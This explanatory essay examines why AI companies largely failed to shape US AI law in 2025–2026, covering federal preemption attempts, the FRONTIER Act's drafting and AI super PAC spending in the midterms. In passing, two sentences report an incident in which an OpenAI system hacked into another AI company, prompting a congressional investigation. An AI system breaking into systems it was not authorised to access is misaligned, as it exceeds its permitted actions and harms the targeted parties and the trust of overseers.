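In California and New York, companies mostly tried to weaken bills that seemed likely to pass. At the federal level, many of them wanted Congress to override the states' AI laws, but Congress declined twice in 2025. It also failed to pass any binding rules for frontier developers. Congress's refusal to override state laws is hard to explain if industry money decides what it passes. Industry money would easily explain the lack of binding rules, but Congress enacts only about 2% of the bills its members introduce, and most of the others fail without any involvement from AI companies.

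### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill because most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the party had 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules limit it to federal spending and revenue. The moratorium didn't obviously qualify, so Ted Cruz rewrote it as a funding condition under which states that wanted a share of new federal broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

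Much of the industry supported a federal ban on state AI laws. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from those laws in March 2025, and the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed, writing in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument".

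The House had already passed the budget bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote alone could have defeated it. The companies' clause got through the House because it was part of a bill of about a thousand pages, not because they had persuaded a majority that states should stop regulating AI.

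The Senate gave opponents more time. Forty state attorneys general had already written to Congress against the ban, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Whatever they thought of AI companies, these officials had a reason to object because the clause would have taken away their own powers.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium threatened her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But a state would lose the exemption if its law put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could argue that almost any law did. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".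 Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment removing the moratorium.

That margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Once Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz, he lacked the votes to keep the ban, and even he voted to remove it. His colleagues had no reason to go on record for a clause that was about to lose. With all 47 Democrats opposed, four Republicans were enough to remove it, so the outcome may have depended on two or three senators. If Blackburn had kept the deal, the companies might have won a five-year ban, and critics would now cite it as proof that industry spending gets results.

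Blackburn was also defending the music industry. Nashville's musicians and record companies wanted to keep Tennessee's law, and they are her constituents just as Google's engineers are Ro Khanna's. The technology companies lost partly to state officials and partly to the music industry, which had the support of a well-placed senator.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders again sought support for new language to block state enforcement of AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. President Trump publicly called for a single federal standard and suggested the defense bill as one way to get it.

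When a disputed clause is attached to a must-pass defense bill, opponents have to vote against soldiers' pay to vote against the clause. But the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans objected to the clause too. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called taking AI regulation away from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech". In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the right place for the measure, and the companies gained nothing from the attempt.

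On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relied on pressure. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money, a condition similar to the one Cruz had tried to write into law. The order also called for the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress. One of those advisers, David Sacks, kept technology investments under an ethics waiver.

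The order gave the companies much less than the moratorium would have. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged other states from acting, but it didn't stop the states whose frontier bills were closest to passing.

The administration's later proposal to Congress was also narrower than the moratorium. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes it as a unified, light-touch approach that leaves states free to enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection. The moratorium's opponents had won on those subjects before negotiations over the next bill began.

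### Why both parties attacked "Big Tech"

Blackburn, DeSantis and most Democrats described overriding state laws as a favor to the largest technology companies. They were largely right about who wanted the moratorium, but that doesn't establish why Cruz or Obernolte supported it, since both had their own arguments against a patchwork of state rules.

The phrase worked so well because people could agree with it for different reasons, and a senator could oppose the moratorium for any one of them without accepting the others. When Blackburn talks about conservatives, she means that technology companies have removed or hidden right-wing opinions online. Democrats are more worried about monopoly power, discrimination and workers. Parents in both parties worry about what chatbots tell their children.

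Senator Marsha Blackburn objected to removing state AI protections before Congress had replaced them, but she did not oppose overriding state laws in principle. According to a summary from her office, her own AI bill would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also override state rules on the same subject. California legislators who conceded that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable also objected to removing state protections before Congress had replaced them.

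Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further than most Democrats in challenging AI companies. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. In September 2026 he opened an investigation into OpenAI after its AI system hacked into another AI company. His record doesn't fit well with the theory that Republicans do what the technology industry wants. But his bill has not become law, so his hostility has hurt the companies little except in votes where they needed his support.

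### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan tried to offer each side something in their June 2026 draft by pairing a three-year limit on state laws with federal duties for frontier developers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), those duties were based heavily on California and New York laws and the bill then awaiting signature in Illinois.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it". It noted that Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and now accepted serious federal requirements. It still thought Congress should reject the draft, though it would have welcomed a similar bill with stronger federal powers and a narrower override.

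The two sides disagreed about which state laws would survive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, replacing them with federal rules that state attorneys general could help enforce. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. California could not have enforced SB 53 whichever term was used.

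*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Lori Trahan, also named two California laws that had little to do with catastrophes. One requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. The other, which the draft would have partly overridden, requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft instead offered voluntary standards and a template for documenting models.

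This part of the draft best supported the charge that it favored industry. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have an obvious reason to dislike publishing summaries of their training data, and the draft would have relieved them of that duty without creating an equivalent federal one. Trahan's office defended the change by saying that the data law applied to developers of every size, including startups and open-source projects. That is a reason to exempt small developers, but the draft could have done so without also exempting large ones such as OpenAI.

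The draft would have required published safety plans and outside audits, and it expressly kept civil rights and consumer privacy laws that apply to everyone. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, therefore also exaggerated when she told the Examiner that it gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". Her concern would be reasonable for a state law that tells developers how to train a chatbot to respond to a suicidal teenager, because a company could argue that such a law regulates the development of a model, even if the state argued that it regulates how the model responds to users.

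House Democrats' AI commission objected that the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the issue, according to McGuireWoods. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The White House was also wary of the draft, but because it was skeptical of any strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating only voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

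Some of the pressure against the draft came from advocates of regulation, even though it required stricter audits than any state did. In the week of its release, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The group's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told Roll Call that overriding the states would be a "generational mistake".

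### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors rewrote the frontier provisions in seven weeks and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act in July. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) with its *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
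| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |
| Length of the federal duties | Three years | No end date |
| Audit of whether a company follows its safety plan | Twice a year, by a licensed verifier | Once a year, by an independent auditor who needs no license |
| Assessment of whether the plan is good enough | Twice a year, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | At least every six months, for very large developers only |
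| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Government power to suspend a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None |

The June draft would have required audits twice a year. Companies would have had a year to comply, and the requirement would have expired after three years, so each company would have faced only four or five audits unless Congress renewed the law. The July bill requires compliance audits once a year but makes them permanent.

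Permanence also makes the July bill's override more valuable to companies. States would lose their power over the subjects it covers for good, instead of for three years. The override is narrower, though, which supporters praised. It no longer affects California's laws on training data and watermarks, since they don't concern catastrophic risk. It also covers only transparency, audits and incident reporting, so on a plain reading a state could still make developers liable for harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

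The July bill sets no later date for its override of state laws, so they would lose their force when the president signed it. Federal safety plans and audits wouldn't be due for another year, and Commerce would have six months to create a way to report incidents. Companies that now have to publish safety plans in California could therefore spend a year with no legal duty to follow them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supported the bill but wanted this gap fixed.

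Another clause would favor developers over time. It would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, the bill could cover fewer of the dangerous models, and only Congress could correct that.

Audits create their own conflicts of interest because the company chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The July bill would forbid the auditor and the company to own any financial interest in each other, and would forbid the company to make payment depend on the findings. It adds further checks on the licensed verifiers who judge very large developers. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, and the Government Accountability Office would report every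 year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

However, the bill would weaken another incentive. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue the licensed verifier only if the harm was death or serious physical injury and the verifier had committed willful misconduct, so a verifier could be careless without having to pay damages. The threat of losing its license might be enough to keep it honest, but that depends on a Commerce Department whose leaders the president appoints.

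The emergency power was the biggest gain for supporters of regulation, though companies gained from it too. An order suspending a model would expire after 45 days unless the government justified a longer one, and the developer could demand a hearing. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. A company worried about sudden, improvised government action might prefer this procedure to current law.

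The FRONTIER Act is weaker on whistleblowers than the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives them no avenue to report violations. This slightly overstates the problem, since any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident to Commerce. But the bill would not protect an employee who did so from being fired. Industry pressure may be the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the bill took only the parts of the June draft that belonged to the commerce committees, and employment law usually goes to other committees.

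Few critics called the July bill a gift to Big Tech. *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, collected praise from safety advocates and policy researchers, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode found the bill meaningfully better than the June draft. Trahan chose favorable comments, but none came from an AI developer, even though companies had been asking for a national standard for over a year.

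Obernolte presented the same bill to Republicans as a way to protect innovation. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he emphasized "clear rules of the road" for developers, and his cosponsor Scott Franklin of Florida stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies. Bullock still thought passing it would be a "pretty heavy lift".

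### Why blocking is easier than passing

Political scientists found this pattern long before AI bills existed. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech studied 98 randomly chosen issues on which people lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed lobbyists and officials on each side and followed the issues for about four years. Policy had not changed at all on roughly six in ten of the issues by the end of that period.

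The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, as did the side that gave more in campaign donations. One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. In the moratorium fight, for example, Anthropic was on the same side as consumer groups with tiny budgets. Having senior government officials as allies helped much more than outspending the other side.

A bill's opponents also have many more chances to win. Suppose a bill must clear seven steps: a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the 60-vote test, final passage in the Senate, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, the bill's overall chance is

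0.8⁷ ≈ 21%.

If a bill must clear seven steps with an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is about 21%. An opponent who cuts the odds at one step to 40% halves the bill's overall chance, to about 10%. A supporter who makes one step certain raises it only to 26%. To double it, supporters would have to raise the odds at all seven steps to about 88%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a president's support can win votes in committee, but opponents still have the advantage.

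Because so few bills become law, it is very hard to show that companies killed any particular AI bill. If 2% of bills usually pass, we would expect about two of the 99 AI bills that POGO counted in the current Congress to become law. Even if no company lobbied against any of them, there would be about a 14% chance that all 99 failed. We would therefore expect few or none of these bills to pass, with or without lobbying.

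Congress can still act when few people object. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. The House had passed it 409–2, and companies including Meta and Snap supported it. Its passage could mean that AI bills pass only with the industry's permission, or that Congress passes popular bills about sexual abuse, but one law isn't enough evidence to tell which.

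Baumgartner and colleagues also cautioned against taking too much comfort from their results, because wealthy groups may have shaped existing policy years earlier and keep what they won when nothing changes. A study of active disputes can also miss subjects that lobbying kept off the agenda.

State laws have changed which side benefits when Congress does not act on frontier AI. Before California passed SB 53, developers faced almost no binding safety rules if Congress did nothing. Now they face separate laws in California, New York and Illinois, and possibly more to come. Companies that want relief from these laws have to get a bill through all seven steps, while advocacy groups can stop it at any one of them. That helps explain why the companies lost in 2025 despite having much more money than the advocacy groups, and why a developer might accept federal audits in exchange for an end to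 new state rules.

### The chief executives ask for regulation

By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight of AI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, found little sign of the quick action in Congress that one would expect if industry simply decided what passes. Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Vice President Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House.

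Members gave less ideological explanations. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it couldn't pass a budget. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, with little result, and a bill on children's online safety had stalled repeatedly.

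Warner's explanation is only partly convincing. The OpenAI hacking incident that summer alarmed lawmakers in both parties and led to hearings, statements and Hawley's investigation, but not to a vote on the FRONTIER Act. Either the incident wasn't frightening enough, or a shock isn't sufficient when the president opposes the response. Congress acted within weeks in 2008 and 2020, but the White House also wanted a bill both times.

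Watchdogs can reasonably reply that a chief executive can ask for regulation in public while the company's lobbyists fight each proposal. Yew and Judge would expect something like this. A more demanding test is whether a company endorses a particular bill, including its penalties and emergency powers, and pays people to get it passed. Public records let outsiders check only the endorsement.

But the disagreement among companies is probably just as important. Musk, Altman and Amodei don't speak for Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had spent a year attacking Anthropic's motives. When companies disagree, a politician will please a donor whichever side they take. Trump's opposition may reflect the views of investors who want few rules, or his own dislike of regulation and of people who warn about AI. In either case, the side with the president had the advantage, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues'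 finding about senior allies better than it fits a ranking of lobbying budgets.

### Trahan's November revisions

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and on November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would keep stronger state laws in force. Carson and Haworth had wanted this concession in June. The federal rules would become a minimum, and California could still require more.

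Letting states go further than the federal rules would also take away much of what companies hoped to get from a federal law. A developer would have to follow the federal rules and still check for stricter state ones. Some companies might still support the bill for its predictable limits on emergency orders, but the trade associations that asked for "preemptive" legislation would have little reason to lobby for it. Republicans who cosponsored the July version to avoid a patchwork of state laws would have to decide whether they wanted federal rules that left the patchwork in place.

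The meaning of "stronger" could also be disputed. A company could argue that the federal audit system is stronger overall than the one in Illinois, and Illinois could answer that its law is stronger for a company that falls below the federal thresholds. The answer depends on the exact wording. Trahan promised in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the full text would follow.

Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January will have to be reintroduced, and Democratic committee chairs will then decide which bills get a hearing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggests that the new majorities could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. The Democrats will control several of the steps at which AI bills have failed, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate,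 and Trump can veto any that pass.

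## What election spending by AI groups achieved in 2026

For most members of Congress, losing their seat would be far worse than any loss an AI bill could cause in their portfolios. Leading the Future's founders built a strategy around the fear of losing a seat. They modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a huge fund, attacked candidates who favored rules the industry disliked and spent on friendly candidates in both parties, as Sledge describes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). An $8 million attack on one candidate is cheap if a hundred other legislators then decide not to regulate AI. Election results are decent evidence of whether an attack defeated its target, but much weaker evidence of how it affected other legislators.

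### The two networks and Meta's committees

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, works through Think Big, a super PAC that backs Democrats; American Mission, which backs Republicans; and a nonprofit called Build American AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, NOTUS reported. Other donors included Ron Conway, the investor who helped Newsom survive his recall election, and the AI company Perplexity.

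Public First has a similar structure. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead its nonprofit, Public First Action, which works with one super PAC for each party and a third for both. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By August, Anthropic had contributed $40 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

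Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition may not change much, because the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigning and Anthropic's on everything else. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026.

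Smaller groups joined Public First's side during the year. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, received money from current and former OpenAI employees and from a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the people funding opposition to Leading the Future therefore work or have worked for the same companies as its main donors.

Meta concentrated on the states, which had passed most of the AI laws it might have to follow. Jenkins cites a New York Times report that Meta's super PACs were ready to spend $65 million on candidates in states including California, Illinois and Texas. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for legislative races there. State races usually cost much less than races for Congress, so the same amount of money could matter more in them. But the main counts of wins and losses cover only federal elections, so it is hard to tell what Meta's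 spending achieved.

### Why the published totals differ

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million the year before, while its filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million. Both numbers could be right, because the larger one included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, and the nonprofits don't file the same reports. NOTUS explains that a nonprofit can run an ad about a candidate's record on AI and report only its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year, as long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

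Transfers within a network can make its fundraising look larger than it was. Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026, so adding up the three committees' receipts counts that $20 million twice.

Spending totals depend on which groups, races and dates they include. The table compares figures from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), and Jenkins, Sledge and Stan.

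| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Leading the Future's super PACs | $23.5 million | Michigan Public |
| June | AI super PACs on both sides | More than $50 million | Rogelberg |
| August | AI super PACs, federal races | $55.5 million | Jenkins |
| October | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| November | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |

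The August and November figures come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure for the midterms, $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the crypto industry. According to Common Dreams, another tracker, AI Money Watch, follows only Leading the Future, so it leaves out Public First's spending.

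Treating money raised as money spent is probably the most common mistake in assessing this spending. Leading the Future described itself as a $140 million network but had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. Even the full $79 million from AI groups is only about 2% of that. AI groups could still dominate a single race, and they spent about a third of their money on one candidate.

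### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future picked him as a target in November 2025 and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. On June 23, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety.

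Other groups brought the total in Bores's favor to nearly $19 million, so his allies outspent his attackers by more than two to one. Their spending also explains why WYSU (2026) put the cost of the fight at more than $23 million and Rogelberg put it at $27 million. Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, also had help, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor he once worked for.

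Leading the Future did not claim credit for the result. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In a news report republished by Encode AI, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He argued it showed how much money AI safety advocates could raise, and that their pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

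Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning the seat. He thought Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's loss because its leaders knew they hadn't caused it.

Some evidence supports this account. A poll for a rival campaign had Bores at just 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and WYSU's assessment was that the many ads and mailers had mostly raised his profile. But his allies were spending $19 million to support him over the same months, and he would probably have won over some undecided voters anyway. The margin was so small that the attack ads could even have cost him the seat, but no one can know how the primary would have gone without them.

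Another, simpler explanation for Leading the Future's silence is that it gained very little on AI policy in that seat, even if it did defeat Bores. Lasher, the winner, supported the same law as Bores, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". In October, he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The group might still have gained if other legislators took the race as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He thinks Leading the Future is signaling that it will target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Lasher had put his name on the same law, and the group did not target him. A cautious legislator could conclude that they can safely vote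 for a frontier bill but not write one.

An ambitious legislator could draw nearly the opposite lesson, because the RAISE Act brought Bores more than twice as much support as opposition. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills. Critics who worry that industry money discourages legislators from regulating AI should also consider whether Public First's money encourages them to write bills.

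### The November results

Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

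White found that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing total on one Senate race in Ohio. Without Ohio, the two industries spent more on winners than on losers, so the combined totals are weak evidence about AI groups. The table shows AI money in the races she described.

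| Race | AI group's spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), by White's earlier count | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (D) |
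| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), mentioning an ad from Alliance for a Better Future | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |
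| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would try to regulate it for their own benefit.

The Democrat won every race in the table except Nebraska, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Democrats had their best midterm in decades, and Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Public First lost in Alabama, where it backed the Republican, and won in Colorado, where it opposed the Republican. A group's results in November therefore depended heavily on which party's candidates it had chosen, so they are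 poor evidence of what voters thought of its AI policy.

The best record among groups favoring stronger rules has the same problem. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a new group that supports regulating AI and data centers, won all six of its races. Politico had described it as a Democratic group attacking Republicans in close races, and political conditions in 2026 strongly favored that approach.

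The ads also make it hard to treat the results as a verdict on AI. The Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs for federal and state candidates, and its researchers told Jenkins that most didn't discuss AI as an issue. Voters can't reject a candidate's position on AI if they have never heard it, but the candidate still knows who paid for the ad and why.

It isn't clear how much voters cared about AI. Before the June primary, the polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI as the 29th most important of 39 issues, though its importance had grown faster than that of any other issue. In a November poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Views may have changed over the summer, but the polls also asked different questions. A voter can call a dozen issues major factors without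 ranking AI above any of the others. Opposition to data centers was much clearer in local ballot measures, which asked about the subject directly. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of the 41 measures.

### Win rates and safe seats

A spokesman for Fairshake told a newsletter that the crypto network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing causes.

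If a share *s* of a group's races are safe and it wins a share *w* of the others, its overall win rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *w*.

White counted about 80% of Fairshake's races as safe and found that it won about 56% of the rest, for an overall win rate of about 91%. If Fairshake had picked sides at random in the competitive races, it would still have won about 90% overall. The overall win rate therefore mostly measures how many safe candidates a group chose to support.

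Most candidates backed by the two AI networks won their primaries. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates by the time of a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and 25 had won and one had lost. Public First had won all its races except the one in New York. Kovacevich points out that AI groups usually support incumbents, who rarely lose primaries regardless of who pays for ads.

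A few of those primaries were close enough for the money to have mattered. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night. According to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), the money likely helped her. It could easily have moved that many votes, but so could many other factors.

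In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. One reason to support near-certain winners is to gain their goodwill. White's *Election results* lists $512,385 of support from crypto and AI super PACs for Josh Gottheimer, who co-chaired the House Democrats' AI commission and won a safe New Jersey seat. He will probably know which groups supported him, and donors find it easier to get meetings with members' senior staff.

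Some of the spending is hard to explain as a reward for supporting light regulation. According to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The group may have wanted to soften his views or to get an easy win.

### The effect on other legislators

Leading the Future never had enough money to attack every supporter of a bill. At $8.1 million each, attacking the six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have cost about $49 million, and attacking the 218 House members needed to pass it would have cost about $1.8 billion. Advertising is cheaper in most districts than in Manhattan, but even at a tenth of the price, attacking 218 members would cost over $170 million. The threat is most plausible against a bill's authors and early sponsors, or when legislators can't tell who will be next.

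The strongest bills like Bores's came after the attack on him. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act exactly a month after Bores lost. Illinois enacted its audit law that same month, even though Leading the Future had spent money on elections there and Meta planned to. The money may still have deterred some legislators, because AI incidents that summer were pushing them toward regulation. But any deterrent effect was too weak to keep the most demanding bills off the agenda.

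Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, faced pressure from the White House to drop his AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors while campaigning for the state senate. He won and said he would keep working on AI. His case shows that a Republican could resist pressure and still win. It also suggests that super PACs weren't the only threat to him, since Republicans usually have more reason to fear President Trump.

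Byron Donalds, the Republican front-runner for governor of Florida, had support from both sides. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help him, while Public First ran ads that cited his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Donalds later announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and signaled support for Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights. He may have been following Florida's voters, but Leading the Future's help didn't win his agreement on every AI issue.

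These politicians all spoke publicly, so they may not be typical of those the money might have frightened. No published survey appears to have asked legislators whether fear of a super PAC affected which bills they sponsored. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, whistleblowers and how to divide AI policy between Congress and the states. The answers would not show whether fear affected legislators, since candidates who want Public First's money have a reason to sound keen on regulation.

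The state sessions that begin in 2027 could provide better evidence of whether the spending deterred legislators from regulating AI. A researcher could count the AI bills each returning legislator sponsored before and after the elections, and compare states where Meta and Leading the Future spent heavily with similar states where they didn't. A drop only in the states with heavy spending would be decent evidence of deterrence, particularly if it occurred among legislators from competitive districts.

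### Candidates who campaigned against the money

Fairshake's reputation rested largely on helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, in 2024. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto company Coinbase, said afterward that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2026 Brown won a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the network.

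AI companies may have had a harder task than the cryptocurrency industry from the start. Few voters have strong feelings about cryptocurrency rules, so a candidate gains little by complaining about that industry's attacks. Carson told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public sentiment than $100 million and 15%. He was boasting rather than citing a poll, but his argument is sound. If voters already distrust AI companies, attack ads from those companies can lead them to support the candidate being attacked.

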